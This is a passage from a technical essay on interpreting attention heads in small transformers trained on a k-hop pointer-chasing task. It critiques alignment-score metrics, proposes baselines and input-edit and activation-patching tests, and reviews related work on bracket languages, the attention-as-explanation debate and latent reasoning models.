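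One kind of heat map shows each head's average score over the ten strings for a given k. It has a row for each head and a column for each of the 16 targets, so the map has 256 cells for the four-layer model and 384 for the six-layer one. A second kind covers all values of k but shows only the best-matching target for each head and k, with stronger colours for higher scores.

The values worked out below are calculations from the definition, not published results. Unless stated otherwise, they ignore rows without a target.

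### Low scores for heads that read from the right position

Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over r positions that always include the right one. Each row then contributes 1/r² to the numerator and 1/r to ‖A‖², so the score is r^(−3/2), which is 0.35 for two positions and 0.125 for four.

Such a head could score 0.35 and still deliver the right letter every time, if the other position always holds information that later layers can ignore. The storage strategy for wide models is a more extreme case. A head that collects the last 22 letters evenly would score about 0.01 for any pointer within that window, even if the MLP then found the correct answer from those letters. A low score therefore shows that the head doesn't concentrate on the target, but the model may still use the information there.

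### Which formula produced the published scores

The published scores don't seem to come from the printed formula. Head 2 in the first layer of the six-layer model scores 0.33, 0.16, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.03 for find^1 to find^5 on the 16-hop task. These scores are high for a first-layer head, because whether a position is on the chain depends on the letter before it, and in layer 1 the vector at that position doesn't yet contain that letter.

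Removing the square from the numerator gives the ordinary cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two tables match:

cosine(A, B) = sum of all entries of A ⊙ B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

With this version, a head that ignores the letters reproduces the row. It gives a quarter of its weight to its own position and reduces the weight by a quarter with each step back. Its scores would be 0.33, 0.17, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. Under the printed formula, the same head would score only 0.05 for find^1 and 0.01 for find^2.

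The scores of a second head support the same conclusion. In the six-layer model trained on 1,000 sequences, the 16 scores of head 2 in layer 1 add up to 1.00. Under the printed formula, almost all of that head's squared attention weight would have to be on the chain, but a head in layer 1 has no reliable way of finding the chain. This is an inference from the numbers, and anyone could check it against the code Sanford and colleagues published.

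The difference doesn't affect decisive heads, because a weight of 0 or 1 is the same after squaring. For heads that spread their attention, it matters a great deal:

| Positions read evenly, including the target | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed formula | 1 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

If the published scores are cosine similarities, they penalise spread-out attention less than the formula suggests. A moderate score is then weaker evidence that the head has found the target, because a head can get one by spreading its attention over many positions.

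### Scores for heads that follow no pointer

A decisive head's score is the fraction of rows in which it hits the target, and it can hit some targets by accident. Take a head that always reads from the preceding position. It matches find^1 whenever the letter two positions back is the same as the current one, X(i − 2) = X(i), because the first hop then goes back one position. In strings where no letter follows itself, this happens with probability 1/(s − 1). The head scores 0.33 with four letters and 0.04 with 26, without comparing any letters.

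The published scores show this accident. The previous-token head in the first layer of the six-layer model scores 0.33 for find^1 and has no visible score for longer pointers, as expected, since two hops always go back at least two positions.

Heads that attend to positions further back also match some targets, but less often. The distance covered by j hops varies, so the best fixed distance is right 15% of the time for find^2 and only 6% of the time for find^8.

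With cosine similarity, a head can score higher by spreading its attention over the likely distances. If its attention depends only on distance, it scores highest by weighting each distance by its probability, apart from small effects at the start of the string. This gives 0.45 for find^1, 0.32 for find^2 and 0.21 for find^8.

On the 16-hop task, three heads in the last layer of the four-layer model best match find^5, find^8 and find^6, with scores of 0.25, 0.17 and 0.31. The best possible scores from distance alone for those targets are 0.24, 0.21 and 0.22. Only the find^6 score is clearly higher, so the size of the other two is no evidence that those heads use the letters on the chain. The way their scores alternate between odd and even numbers of hops is better evidence, because scores based on distance would change smoothly from one target to the next.

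### A possible cause of the checkerboard

Sanford and colleagues suspect that inference without pointer chasing produces the checkerboard, but don't describe this inference. One candidate is a head that attends to earlier copies of the current letter. The chain is more likely to be back at the starting letter after an even number of hops than after an odd one, so such a head's attention would overlap more with find^j when j is even.

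An attention head that attended only to the latest earlier copy of the current letter would score 0.33 for find^2 and zero for every other target. That copy is just before find^1(i), and the second hop goes back exactly one position a third of the time.

Head 1 in layer 2 of the four-layer model roughly fits this description. On 16 hops, it scores 0.04, 0.22, 0.10, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.05 for find^1 to find^6, and find^2 is its best match for every k. No position has a stored 2-hop pointer yet at layer 2, so the head cannot be following one, and matching its own letter is a more natural explanation.

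Other heads score higher on odd numbers of hops. An induction head would do this if it put some weight on older matches as well as the latest one. If each match got 70% as much weight as the next more recent one, the cosine scores for find^1 to find^5 would be 0.71, 0, 0.22, 0.03 and 0.09. Head 3 in layer 2 has a similar pattern, with scores of 0.64, 0.05, 0.19, 0.03 and 0.05.

But matching the starting letter cannot explain the strongest alternation, where head 2 of the last layer scores far higher for eight hops than for seven or nine. The probability of being back at the starting letter hardly alternates by then, at 23% after seven hops, 26.5% after eight and 24% after nine. To separate eight hops from seven and nine this sharply, the model needs some information about the intermediate letters on the chain.

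Imprecise hops could still preserve whether the total number of hops is odd or even. If a head in an early layer sometimes reads from find^3 instead of find^1, each mistake adds two hops. Two reads in a row then cover two, four or six hops, so the total is always even. A model that made these mistakes would also beat chance, because the letter two hops from the right one is correct half the time.

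The heat maps that cover all values of k give this idea some support. For head 2 in the last layer of the four-layer model, the best match has the same parity as k for all 16 values. The six-layer model has a similar pattern even though it solves the task. In its last layer, head 1's best match always has the same parity as k, and head 2's always has the opposite parity.

If this account is right, the checkerboard in the deeper layers reflects inaccurate pointer chasing, contrary to what Sanford and colleagues suspect. Both explanations are untested. A larger alphabet would help test the role of repeated letters, because with 26 letters a chain returns to the letter it visited two hops earlier only 8% of the time.

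### Choosing the best of many matches

The maps that cover all k keep only each head's highest score among 16 targets, which raises the score even of a head that follows no pointer. For example, a head that always reads from ten positions back averages 0.02 over the 16 targets but scores 0.09 on its best match, find^4. Choosing the clearest of four heads in a layer, as one might for an illustration, raises the expected score further.

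Random variation between strings is a smaller problem. Ten strings contain about 950 rows with a 1-hop pointer, and the six-layer model's three first-layer heads that behave like previous-token heads all score between 0.32 and 0.34. Choosing the target on one set of strings and measuring the score on another would remove most of the remaining error, but not the accidental overlaps, which are the same in every set.

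*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows one way to allow for this kind of choice. It tests whether four heads that matter for a language model's performance also score highly for copying text. Four heads drawn at random from the 192 would all rank in the top 38 with probability 0.0013. The probability rises to 0.013 when the test shuffles the scores among the heads 10,000 times and repeats the selection each time, including the choice among three types of score and three cut-offs. The equivalent for the k-hop models would be to take the best of 16 targets for every comparison head as well.

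### Baselines for the scores

Researchers who study attention in language models have used simple baselines since at least 2019. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) measures how often a head's largest weight goes to a word with a certain grammatical relation to the current one. It counts a head as syntactic only if it is at least 10% more accurate than a rule that always picks the most common relative position.

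*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) uses a similar fixed-offset rule. Some heads in BERT beat the rule by a wide margin on particular relations, but on many relations the improvement was slight. Across all relations, the best head found the right word 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for a rule that links neighbouring words. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut and colleagues (2019) likewise found specialist heads for some relations, but no head significantly better than a trivial baseline at parsing whole sentences.

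Attention at a fixed offset is an even more important baseline for k-hop, because short hops are common. A second baseline should match letters without following the chain, like the head that attends to the latest copy of its own letter.

Untrained models provide a third comparison. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed it for methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. The researchers applied each method to a trained network and to a randomly initialised one with the same architecture. In a second test, they compared a network trained on the true labels with one trained on shuffled labels. If a method gives similar explanations for both networks in either test, those explanations cannot depend on what the network learned.

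*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be standard. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to photographs of people, because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper reports similar false findings from a language model with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest false findings, but some results are well above chance and still no better than a random network's.

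An untrained k-hop model would attend almost evenly to all earlier positions, so its cosine scores would be about 0.13 for find^1 and 0.07 for find^8. Sanford and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained model.

The fourth baseline is a shuffled target, and the method of shuffling matters. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) randomly rearranges a head's attention weights over the earlier positions, excluding the current token and the first token, which often attracts attention regardless of content. This test would be too easy to pass on k-hop. A previous-token head would lose nearly all its overlap with find^1 when its weights moved to random positions, so its accidental overlap of 0.33 would look highly significant.

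A better test would score each head against the find^j pattern of a different random string, which has the same distribution of distances but doesn't depend on the letters in the head's input. A previous-token head would still score 0.33. A perfect find^1 head would fall from 1 to 0.20, because two independent hops cover the same distance one time in five, and a perfect find^8 head would fall to 0.04.

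The next table compares these baselines with the highest published scores on the 16-hop task. It uses cosine similarity, and the row for untrained models accounts for missing targets.

| Head | find^1 | find^2 | find^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads from the preceding position | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Best possible weighting by distance | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Reads the latest copy of its own letter | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
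| Untrained, almost even attention | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Perfect head, with another string's pattern | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Best head in the four-layer model | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Best head in the six-layer model | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The six-layer model scores far above every baseline for all three pointers. The four-layer model also does for find^1, but its lead is much smaller for find^2 and gone for find^8.

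Another common comparison is with random heads from the same model, but a strong claim needs many of them. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares selected sets of heads in a model for images and text with 20 random sets from the same layers. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is too large to remain significant after correcting for the study's 12 settings, and a small enough p-value would require at least 239 random sets. In a k-hop model with four heads per layer, each head can be compared with only three others in its layer, so researchers would need to train the model many times from different random starting points.

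### What a score near 1 establishes

Rows without a target limit how high a score can go. In a string of 99 letters over an alphabet of four, j hops are impossible from the last j positions on each of the three long chains and from the first letter. The row for the token that specifies k has no target either, so 3j + 2 of the 100 rows lack one. If a head is decisive in those rows too, its highest possible score is the square root of the fraction of rows that have a target, which is 0.97 for find^1, 0.86 for find^8 and 0.71 for find^16.

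The six-layer model's 0.77 for find^8 is therefore closer to a perfect result than it looks. If that head is decisive everywhere, it hits the target in about 90% of the rows that have one. The model's 0.93 for find^1 corresponds to about 95%. These scores are also consistent across inputs. No string can score above 1, so an average of 0.93 over ten strings means that even the lowest-scoring string scored at least 0.3.

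A score this close to the maximum means that the head puts nearly all its weight on find^j(i) at nearly every position. For a long pointer such as find^8, a head couldn't do this by attending at a fixed distance or by matching the starting letter. By the time the head computes its weights, the model must already have enough information about the chain to pick out a position eight hops away. The score doesn't show how the model obtained that information or whether the answer depends on what the head reads there.

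## Why attention patterns do not fix the computation

A head reads from a position when it puts attention weight there. The model uses that information only if changing it would change the output. An attention matrix shows which positions a head reads from, but not the later steps that determine whether the model uses the information.

### From reading to using

Write x(j) for the vector at position j before a layer, and V for the matrix that turns it into a value vector. The head then adds this to the vector at position i:

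sum over all j of A(i, j) · V x(j)

A head can put all its weight on one position and take only part of the information there, or nothing useful, because V is separate from the attention weights. The model adds the outputs of all heads to the existing vector x(i), so one head can cancel another. The MLP then transforms the sum in a way that the attention matrix doesn't show. Later layers may not use the part of the vector that the head wrote to.

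A perfect attention pattern can be misleading. For example, suppose layer 2 of a one-hop model has two heads, and the input is again baebcabebdea.

- Head 1 puts all its weight on find^1(i) wherever that pointer exists. At position 12 it attends to position 7, which holds the correct answer, b. But its value vector is the same at every position, with a 1 in coordinate 13 and zeros elsewhere.
- Head 2 spreads its attention evenly over all positions so far. Its value vectors put each letter into a separate coordinate, and the MLP searches the collected string for the answer, as in the storage strategy for wide models.

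Head 1 always adds the same vector, because the vectors it averages are identical and the weights in each row sum to 1. We could replace its attention matrix with any other without changing the model's outputs. If head 2 failed, the model could no longer compute the answer.

Head 1, the useless head, would get the higher alignment score. If it is decisive in every row, its cosine similarity score for find^1 is 0.76, the maximum for this string, while head 2 scores 0.21. A researcher who used these scores to choose which head to study would therefore choose head 1.

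*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any query and key matrices in a transformer, some choice of output weights makes the model give the same output on every input. The proof sets those weights to zero. No model that has learned a task would have such weights, but the result means that attention matrices alone cannot establish what a model computes.

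Inspecting any other single weight matrix doesn't determine the computation either. Wen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large transformer with random weights can be made to approximate any smaller transformer of a given size and with bounded weights by setting some of the large one's weights to zero. The large transformer has four times as many layers as the smaller one. About half of its layers do the computation, and the rest pass their input on nearly unchanged. Since these idle layers can be anywhere, two models that compute different functions can have exactly the same weights in any one chosen matrix.

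### Bracket languages

These results leave open whether training produces uninformative attention on a real task. Wen and colleagues studied this with Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly nested brackets of several types. For example, [()] is correctly nested, but ([)] isn't. The model reads the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. Any opening bracket may follow unless the nesting has reached its maximum depth, but a closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

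The textbook method keeps a stack of unmatched opening brackets. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives, so the top of the stack always determines which closing bracket is allowed. A transformer could do the equivalent by attending to the latest unmatched opening bracket. Ebrahimi and colleagues observed such stack-like attention in trained models in 2020, and Yao and colleagues supported it with a mathematical construction in 2021.

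Wen and colleagues show that many other attention patterns work equally well. They analyse two-layer transformers in which each bracket's vector after layer 1 depends only on the bracket's type and depth. The depth is the number of brackets open at that point, including the bracket itself if it is an opening one. The only requirement for layer 2 is that matched pairs have no effect on the prediction.

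The prefix ([() shows how this is possible with uniform attention. The value vector of each opening bracket points in a direction that encodes its type and depth, and the value vector of its matching closing bracket points in the opposite direction. The last two brackets cancel, so the average contains only a round bracket at depth 1 and a square bracket at depth 2. The current depth is 2, so the MLP selects the square bracket and predicts that ] is the only closing bracket allowed. No head attends to the [ more than to the other brackets.

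Uniform attention isn't the only possibility. A head can give every opening bracket three times as much weight as its partner if the partner's value vector is three times as long. What matters is that this ratio stays the same whichever closing bracket the model is currently processing. In terms of the attention scores before the softmax, the balance condition is

score(q, opening bracket) − score(q, its partner) = c

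for every closing bracket q after which at least one bracket is still open. The constant c can be different for different types and depths.

Wen and colleagues prove that the contributions of matched brackets must cancel for a model to predict optimally on strings of every length, provided that every bracket contributes something to the output. If a matched pair did not cancel, inserting it many times would make its contribution outweigh everything else. After layer normalization rescaled the total, the model could no longer identify which earlier bracket was unmatched. The condition is also sufficient if the vectors from layer 1 are linearly independent and the model has a suitable value matrix and six-layer MLP. For models with nearly optimal loss on strings of length N, a weaker version holds, in which the effect of a matched pair must shrink in proportion to 1/N.

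A two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate bracket strings of any length. It needs a start token but no information about positions beyond the causal mask. The first layer's averaging gives the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, divided by the length. The MLP can get the length from the start token's share of the average, and then calculate the depth. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these reached more than 99% accuracy.

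### Different attention after every training run

Many attention patterns are provably possible, and Wen and colleagues tested whether training produces them. They trained two-layer models, with one head per layer and a width of 50, on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their second-layer attention patterns were not stack-like. The patterns varied with the random starting weights, the learning rate and how the model encoded positions.

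To measure this variation, the researchers trained models with and without position encodings, using 40 random starting points for each kind. They ran the models on the same string of 16 brackets and calculated the squared distance between pairs of attention matrices. The average was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without them. For random attention matrices it was 2.85, so the trained models' patterns were only a little more alike than random ones.

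The variation almost disappeared when the researchers fixed the first layer's output to encode only type and depth. The average distance fell to 0.24 with one of the encodings they tried. When the first layer is free to learn, different runs can split the computation between the layers differently, which changes the second layer's attention.

A measure that combined attention with value vectors was more informative than the shape of the attention. Wen and colleagues calculated each model's imbalance, meaning how far it was from cancelling matched pairs of brackets, then tested the models on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as the training strings. Models with larger imbalances tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues also added a training objective that penalised changes in a model's predictions when matched brackets were added in front of a string. This reduced the imbalance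 and improved accuracy on long strings.

These results don't transfer directly to the k-hop task. Sums that cancel suit brackets because a matched pair doesn't affect what may follow. In a k-hop string, the chain can stop at almost any letter, so the model can't discard letters in the same way. A wide k-hop model still has more than one option, because it can either attend to one position on the chain or collect many positions and search them in the MLP. The bracket results show that a model with unstructured attention may have a correct method, so the four-layer k-hop model could have one too, even though its heads spread their attention over many positions.

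Attention patterns can also mislead by looking meaningful when the task doesn't require attention. Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy bracket strings, which requires no interaction between positions. One four-layer model reached more than 96% accuracy, yet it attended to particular types of bracket in layer 2, to closing brackets in layer 3, and to everything except one type of closing bracket in layer 4. A one-layer model with more than 90% accuracy also seemed to attend only to closing brackets.

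None of these patterns helps with copying. Residual connections already carry each bracket forward at its own position, so the model can output it without any attention. Another four-layer model attended partly to the current position, which is a valid way to copy, and partly to closing brackets, which does not help. A researcher who saw only the attention to closing brackets might conclude that the model was parsing the nesting.

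Wen and colleagues limit their conclusion to methods that examine one component at a time. They say that interpretable attention can still emerge, and that their results don't contradict research that traces a whole circuit through a particular model.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already debating this question in 2019, mostly for recurrent networks with a single attention layer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied bidirectional LSTMs with attention. These networks read a text word by word in both directions, then average the resulting vectors using attention weights. People often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reason for the network's prediction.

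Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explained a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They ranked words by attention weight and by how strongly the prediction responded to small changes in them. The average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In one negative film review, the model put most of its attention on the word "waste". They found a different set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction.

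This is probably partly because an LSTM's vector at one word also contains information about its neighbours, so attention to "was" can pick up information from "waste". When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processed each word separately, the average correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the findings on correlation but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text, without finding a trained model that would produce them. Even if other weights would have given the same answer, the original ones could still be one of several valid explanations.

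"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the network needed its attention by making it uniform, and the results were mixed. In sorting news articles into world and business, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. In recognising diabetes from hospital notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with uniform weights. It scored 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. The LSTM's weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. But on another medical task, the alternative weights worked just as well, scoring 0.932 compared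 with 0.931 for the LSTM's weights.

Both papers can be right because they use different standards. Attention may carry information about the task without being the only explanation of a prediction. We need the stricter standard for the k-hop models because we want to know which algorithm produced the answer.

### Patterns in latent reasoning models

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut and CODI, two latent reasoning models, which replace written reasoning steps with vectors. Both models feed the vector from one step back in as the input to the next. Earlier researchers had found patterns in these vectors that looked like recognisable algorithms. Aswal and colleagues tested whether the same patterns appeared in models without the mechanism that was supposed to produce them.

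Every model started as GPT-2 small and was trained on one of two tasks. In the first, the model must identify which nodes in a graph of logical relations can be reached from a starting node. This resembles pointer chasing, except that a node can have several outgoing links. The second task consists of school arithmetic word problems.

Coconut learns through a series of stages in which latent steps gradually replace the written ones. CODI learns by imitating a version of itself that writes its steps out. The controls changed one element at a time:

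- The pause-token model went through the same stages as Coconut but did not feed any vectors back. Its latent steps were learned tokens that were the same for every question.
- The mixed-stage model kept Coconut's feedback but took 30% of its training from stages other than the current one.
- Two further models had no latent training. One was the original GPT-2, and the other learned to write out its reasoning.

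Earlier researchers had described Coconut's steps on graphs as breadth-first search, which explores all nodes one link away, then all nodes two links away, and so on. Their evidence was the probabilities the model gave to node names after each step, not its attention patterns. Coconut first spread its probability over several candidates, then concentrated it on those that led to the target.

The pause-token model did the same without feedback. The table shows how often, in percent, each model's most probable candidate led to the target, along with the model's accuracy on the task. Each step after the first goes one link deeper into the graph, so the figures after four steps cover only 182 of the 500 test graphs, compared with 461 at the start.

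| Model | Before any latent step | After four steps | Accuracy on graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 63.8 | 92.9 | 98.0 |
| Pause tokens, no feedback | 65.1 | 97.3 | 95.4 |
| Mixed stages, with feedback | 90.7 | 70.9 | 96.0 |
| CODI | 64.4 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Written reasoning | 84.2 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| Original GPT-2 | 81.3 | 57.7 | 2.4 |

The mixed-stage model had the feedback but showed the reverse pattern, and still got 96% of the questions right. The pattern therefore depends more on the training stages than on the feedback that was supposed to cause it. The original GPT-2 could hardly do the task. It often ranked a correct candidate first, but it gave the candidates very little total probability.

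The claim about arithmetic was that CODI used its latent steps to store intermediate results. Aswal and colleagues tested this by applying the model's output layer to the vector at each step and checking whether the resulting tokens matched a number from the correct solution. They matched in 41.5% of CODI's steps and 62.1% of the pause-token model's. Although more of its steps matched, the pause-token model solved only 26.4% of the problems, compared with 41.8% for CODI.

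Attention was also a poor guide to the computation. Aswal and colleagues measured how much the last token before the answer attended to the latent steps. On graphs, the pause-token model attended to its latent steps, while Coconut and CODI mostly did not attend to theirs. The original GPT-2 and the model trained on written reasoning had never learned to use latent steps, yet both attended substantially to them when the researchers inserted them.

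### What happened without the latent steps

Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent steps altogether and tested the models again. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Graphs | Graphs, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
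| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Coconut's accuracy on graphs fell by 0.2 points, or one question out of 500, so the model could answer the questions without whatever produced the apparent breadth-first search. The pause-token model did equally well without the steps it had attended to heavily.

On arithmetic, Coconut lost more than three-quarters of its accuracy. Part of this loss could come from the unfamiliar format, because by the end of Coconut's training, latent steps have replaced the written ones. In another test, which kept the format the same, the researchers gave the model a different question and replaced selected vectors with those from the original question. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent steps together was the most effective way to bring back Coconut's original answer. On graphs, restoring them had almost no effect, while restoring the question's vectors had a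 large effect.

The mixed-stage model did better on arithmetic without its latent steps, which shows that latent steps can also do harm. This is possibly because it had kept training on stages with written reasoning and could write out its reasoning instead. It scored 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of the model that always writes out its steps.

A model that can do without certain vectors may still respond to them when they are present. Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions in the latent vectors to which the loss was most sensitive. Removing those directions did not affect accuracy on graphs, but greatly amplifying them changed more of Coconut's and the pause-token model's answers than amplifying random directions did. The pause-token model also became unreliable on graphs when the researchers replaced the question-specific part of its latent vectors with an average, and it did better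 with no latent steps than with distorted ones.

For this reason, Aswal and colleagues describe the influence of latent steps as a matter of degree. They also acknowledge that strong amplification can push a network into states that never occur in normal use. A changed answer under those conditions is therefore weak evidence about how the network normally works.

When the experiments were repeated with a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing Coconut's latent steps again made no difference on graphs and again cut its arithmetic accuracy, this time from 33.2% to 12.1%. The mixed-stage model's improvement did not recur. In GPT-2, CODI's latent steps had alternated between readable numbers and other tokens, but this pattern disappeared in Llama. Removing the latent steps still lowered CODI's accuracy, from 44.6% to 23.5%, so the model depended on them even without the pattern.

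These experiments used different models from the small k-hop transformers, and most of the patterns were not attention patterns. They still show why a recognisable pattern needs to be checked against a model that lacks the proposed mechanism. Sanford and colleagues compared models of different depths, but they did not compare the six-layer model with one that performed equally well without pointer doubling.

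### What attention can still tell us

Attention matrices are still useful for choosing what to test. The six-layer k-hop model has about two dozen heads, and the alignment scores show which ones might carry a particular pointer. This leaves a researcher with far fewer combinations of heads and positions to search. High scores for long pointers are also evidence that the model has already computed something about the chain, whether or not the answer depends on it.

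Evidence on whether heads with interpretable patterns matter more than others is mixed. Wen and colleagues compare two studies from 2019. Kovaleva and colleagues switched off one head at a time in BERT and found that, on most tasks, the most important head in each layer tended not to be interpretable. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* removed heads gradually while the rest of the model continued to train, and most of the surviving heads had recognisable functions. Wen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the second method lets the remaining heads adapt. But after adapting, those heads may no longer do what they did in the original model.

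Attention weights can also rule out a head copying information directly from one position to another. If A(i, j) is zero, the head's output at position i contains nothing from the value vector at position j. In practice, softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero to a position that the causal mask allows, so the contribution is only bounded by the weight times the length of the value vector. A small weight can therefore still allow a large contribution if the value vector is long enough.

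The information can still arrive through another position. In pointer doubling, position 12 of the example string gets the c at position 5 by reading the copy stored at position 7. We would have to check every such route through the model to rule out influence from position 5.

Information can take many routes between two positions in a transformer. At each layer, it can stay where it is or move to any later position. Over four layers, it can reach a position 48 places later, the average distance for 16 hops, in 20,825 ways, even without counting the choice of head. When heads put nearly all their attention on one position, many of these routes carry almost no information. When heads spread their attention, as many do in the four-layer model on 16 hops, the attention matrices rule out far fewer routes.

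An attention matrix is also limited, even for a single head, because it describes only one input. In baebcabebdea, an ideal one-hop head at position 12 attends to position 7 and gives no weight to positions 9 and 10. If we change the b at position 9 to an a, that becomes the latest earlier a, so the head attends to position 10 instead and the answer changes from b to d. The original answer therefore depended on position 9 not being an a, even though the head gave that position no weight. Only the causal mask guarantees that a position has no influence, because it blocks later positions whatever letters they hold.

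## Tests that tell pointer chasing from guessing

Changing letters in the input is the simplest way to test whether a model follows the chain. The task's definition determines the correct answer for every edited string, so we can check the model's answers without looking inside it.

### Editing single letters

In baebcabebdea, the 2-hop chain from the final a goes through the b at position 7 to the c at position 5. The table shows how five edits affect the correct answer.

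| Edit | New string | Chain | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baebcabebdea | 12 → 7 → 5 | c |
| Position 5, c to d | baebdabebdea | 12 → 7 → 5 | d |
| Position 7, b to c | baebcacebdea | 12 → 7 → 6 | a |
| Position 3, e to c | bacbcabebdea | 12 → 7 → 5 | c |
| Position 8, e to a | baebcababdea | 12 → 9 → 8 | a |
| Position 6, a to d | baebcdbebdea | 12 → 3 → none | null |

The edit at position 5 replaces the answer itself. A model that always read from seven positions back would pass this test but fail when the b at position 7 becomes a c. It would still answer c, but the second hop now searches for an earlier c and arrives at the a after it. The edit at position 3 should make no difference, because no hop reaches that far left. However, this edit adds a c, so a model that counts letters might also stay with c. Changing the e to d instead avoids this problem and leaves c as the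 correct answer.

Guessing rules do badly on these edits. The most common letter is "b" in the original string and in the versions edited at positions 3 and 5, so a model that names the most common letter gets all three wrong. A model that repeats the starting letter always answers "a", which is wrong for the original string and right only by luck for the version edited at position 7. A pair of original and edited strings should therefore count as correct only if the model gets both right.

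Swapping two letters makes the test stricter. Swapping the c at position 5 with the d at position 10 gives baebdabebcea, which changes the answer from c to d but keeps the letter counts the same. Any rule that uses only letter counts and the starting letter gives the same output for both strings, so it cannot get both right.

Pairs like this could also help explain the four-layer model's 39% accuracy on 16 hops. If its successes on the two strings were independent, it would get both right about 15% of the time. If it reliably solved 19% of the chains and guessed uniformly on the rest, which would also give 39% accuracy on single strings, it would get both right about 24% of the time.

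The edits have to keep neighbouring letters different, as in the training strings. In baebcabebdea, 27 single-letter edits meet this condition, and 14 of them change the 2-hop answer. Each edit also requires working out the new chain, because it can affect more than one hop. From position 11, for example, the chain goes 11 → 9 → 8 → 4 → 2. Replacing the e at position 8 with c makes the 2-hop answer a, not c, because the first hop relied on that e. It now goes to position 4 instead, and the second hop goes from there to the a at position 2.

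Changing a letter in the middle of the chain sends the remaining hops onto another chain that never rejoins the old one, except when a hop goes back only one position, as about a third of hops do. A model that kept following the old chain would then read from the wrong positions until the end. With a four-letter alphabet, the old and new answers still agree about a quarter of the time, so pairs with matching answers are best left out.

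### Swapping activations

The same kind of test works inside a model. In an interchange intervention, or activation patching, researchers run the model on two strings, copy an activation (such as the vector at one position after one layer) from one run into the other, and run the remaining layers. A hypothesis about what the copied activation holds should predict the exact new answer.

A three-layer model can solve two hops either by pointer doubling or by making one hop after another. With doubling, position 12 in layer 3 copies the c stored at position 7. With one hop at a time, position 12 searches for an earlier b and reads from position 5 directly.

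We can tell these methods apart by running the model on baebcabebdea and copying in one vector from its run on baebdabebdea, which has d instead of c at position 5. The table gives the predicted answers.

| Vector copied after layer 2 | Pointer doubling | One hop at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Position 7 | d | c |
| Position 5 | c | d |
| Position 9 | c | c |

Another swap can show whether position 12 holds a pointer at all. The string baebcababdea has an a at position 8, so the first hop goes to position 9, and the 2-hop answer is a. Suppose we copy the vector at position 12 after layer 2 from this string into the original. If the vector holds a pointer to position 9, layer 3 will follow it in the original string, where the next hop leads to the e at position 8. The model should then answer e, which is not the answer to either string. If the model had already computed the final answer by layer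 2, it would answer a. If the vector held nothing relevant, the model would still answer c.

Sanford and colleagues claim that training recovers a model similar to their construction. One could test this on 16 hops by replacing the vector at find^8(i) after layer 5 of the six-layer model with the corresponding vector from a run on another string. That vector should hold the letter eight hops further on, so the answer should change to the corresponding letter from the other string. Other heads in the last layer read from five, seven or nine hops back and may carry the old answer, so several vectors may have to be replaced together. In the four-layer model, replacing the vectors along the chain one at a time would show how far the model follows it.

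Deleting a head is a less specific test. Both versions of the three-layer model rely on the same heads in layers 1 and 2, so deleting one would break both methods. The fall in accuracy would show that the head matters, but not which method the model uses.

### Following chains of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) used such swaps in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* to find out how a transformer learns to follow chains of variables. Each program had 16 lines that set a variable to a digit or to another variable, and a final line that asked for a variable's value. A program might contain b = 8, q = b and z = q, and then ask for z. The answer is 8, three hops away. The remaining lines formed other chains, some of which branched off the one that led to the answer.

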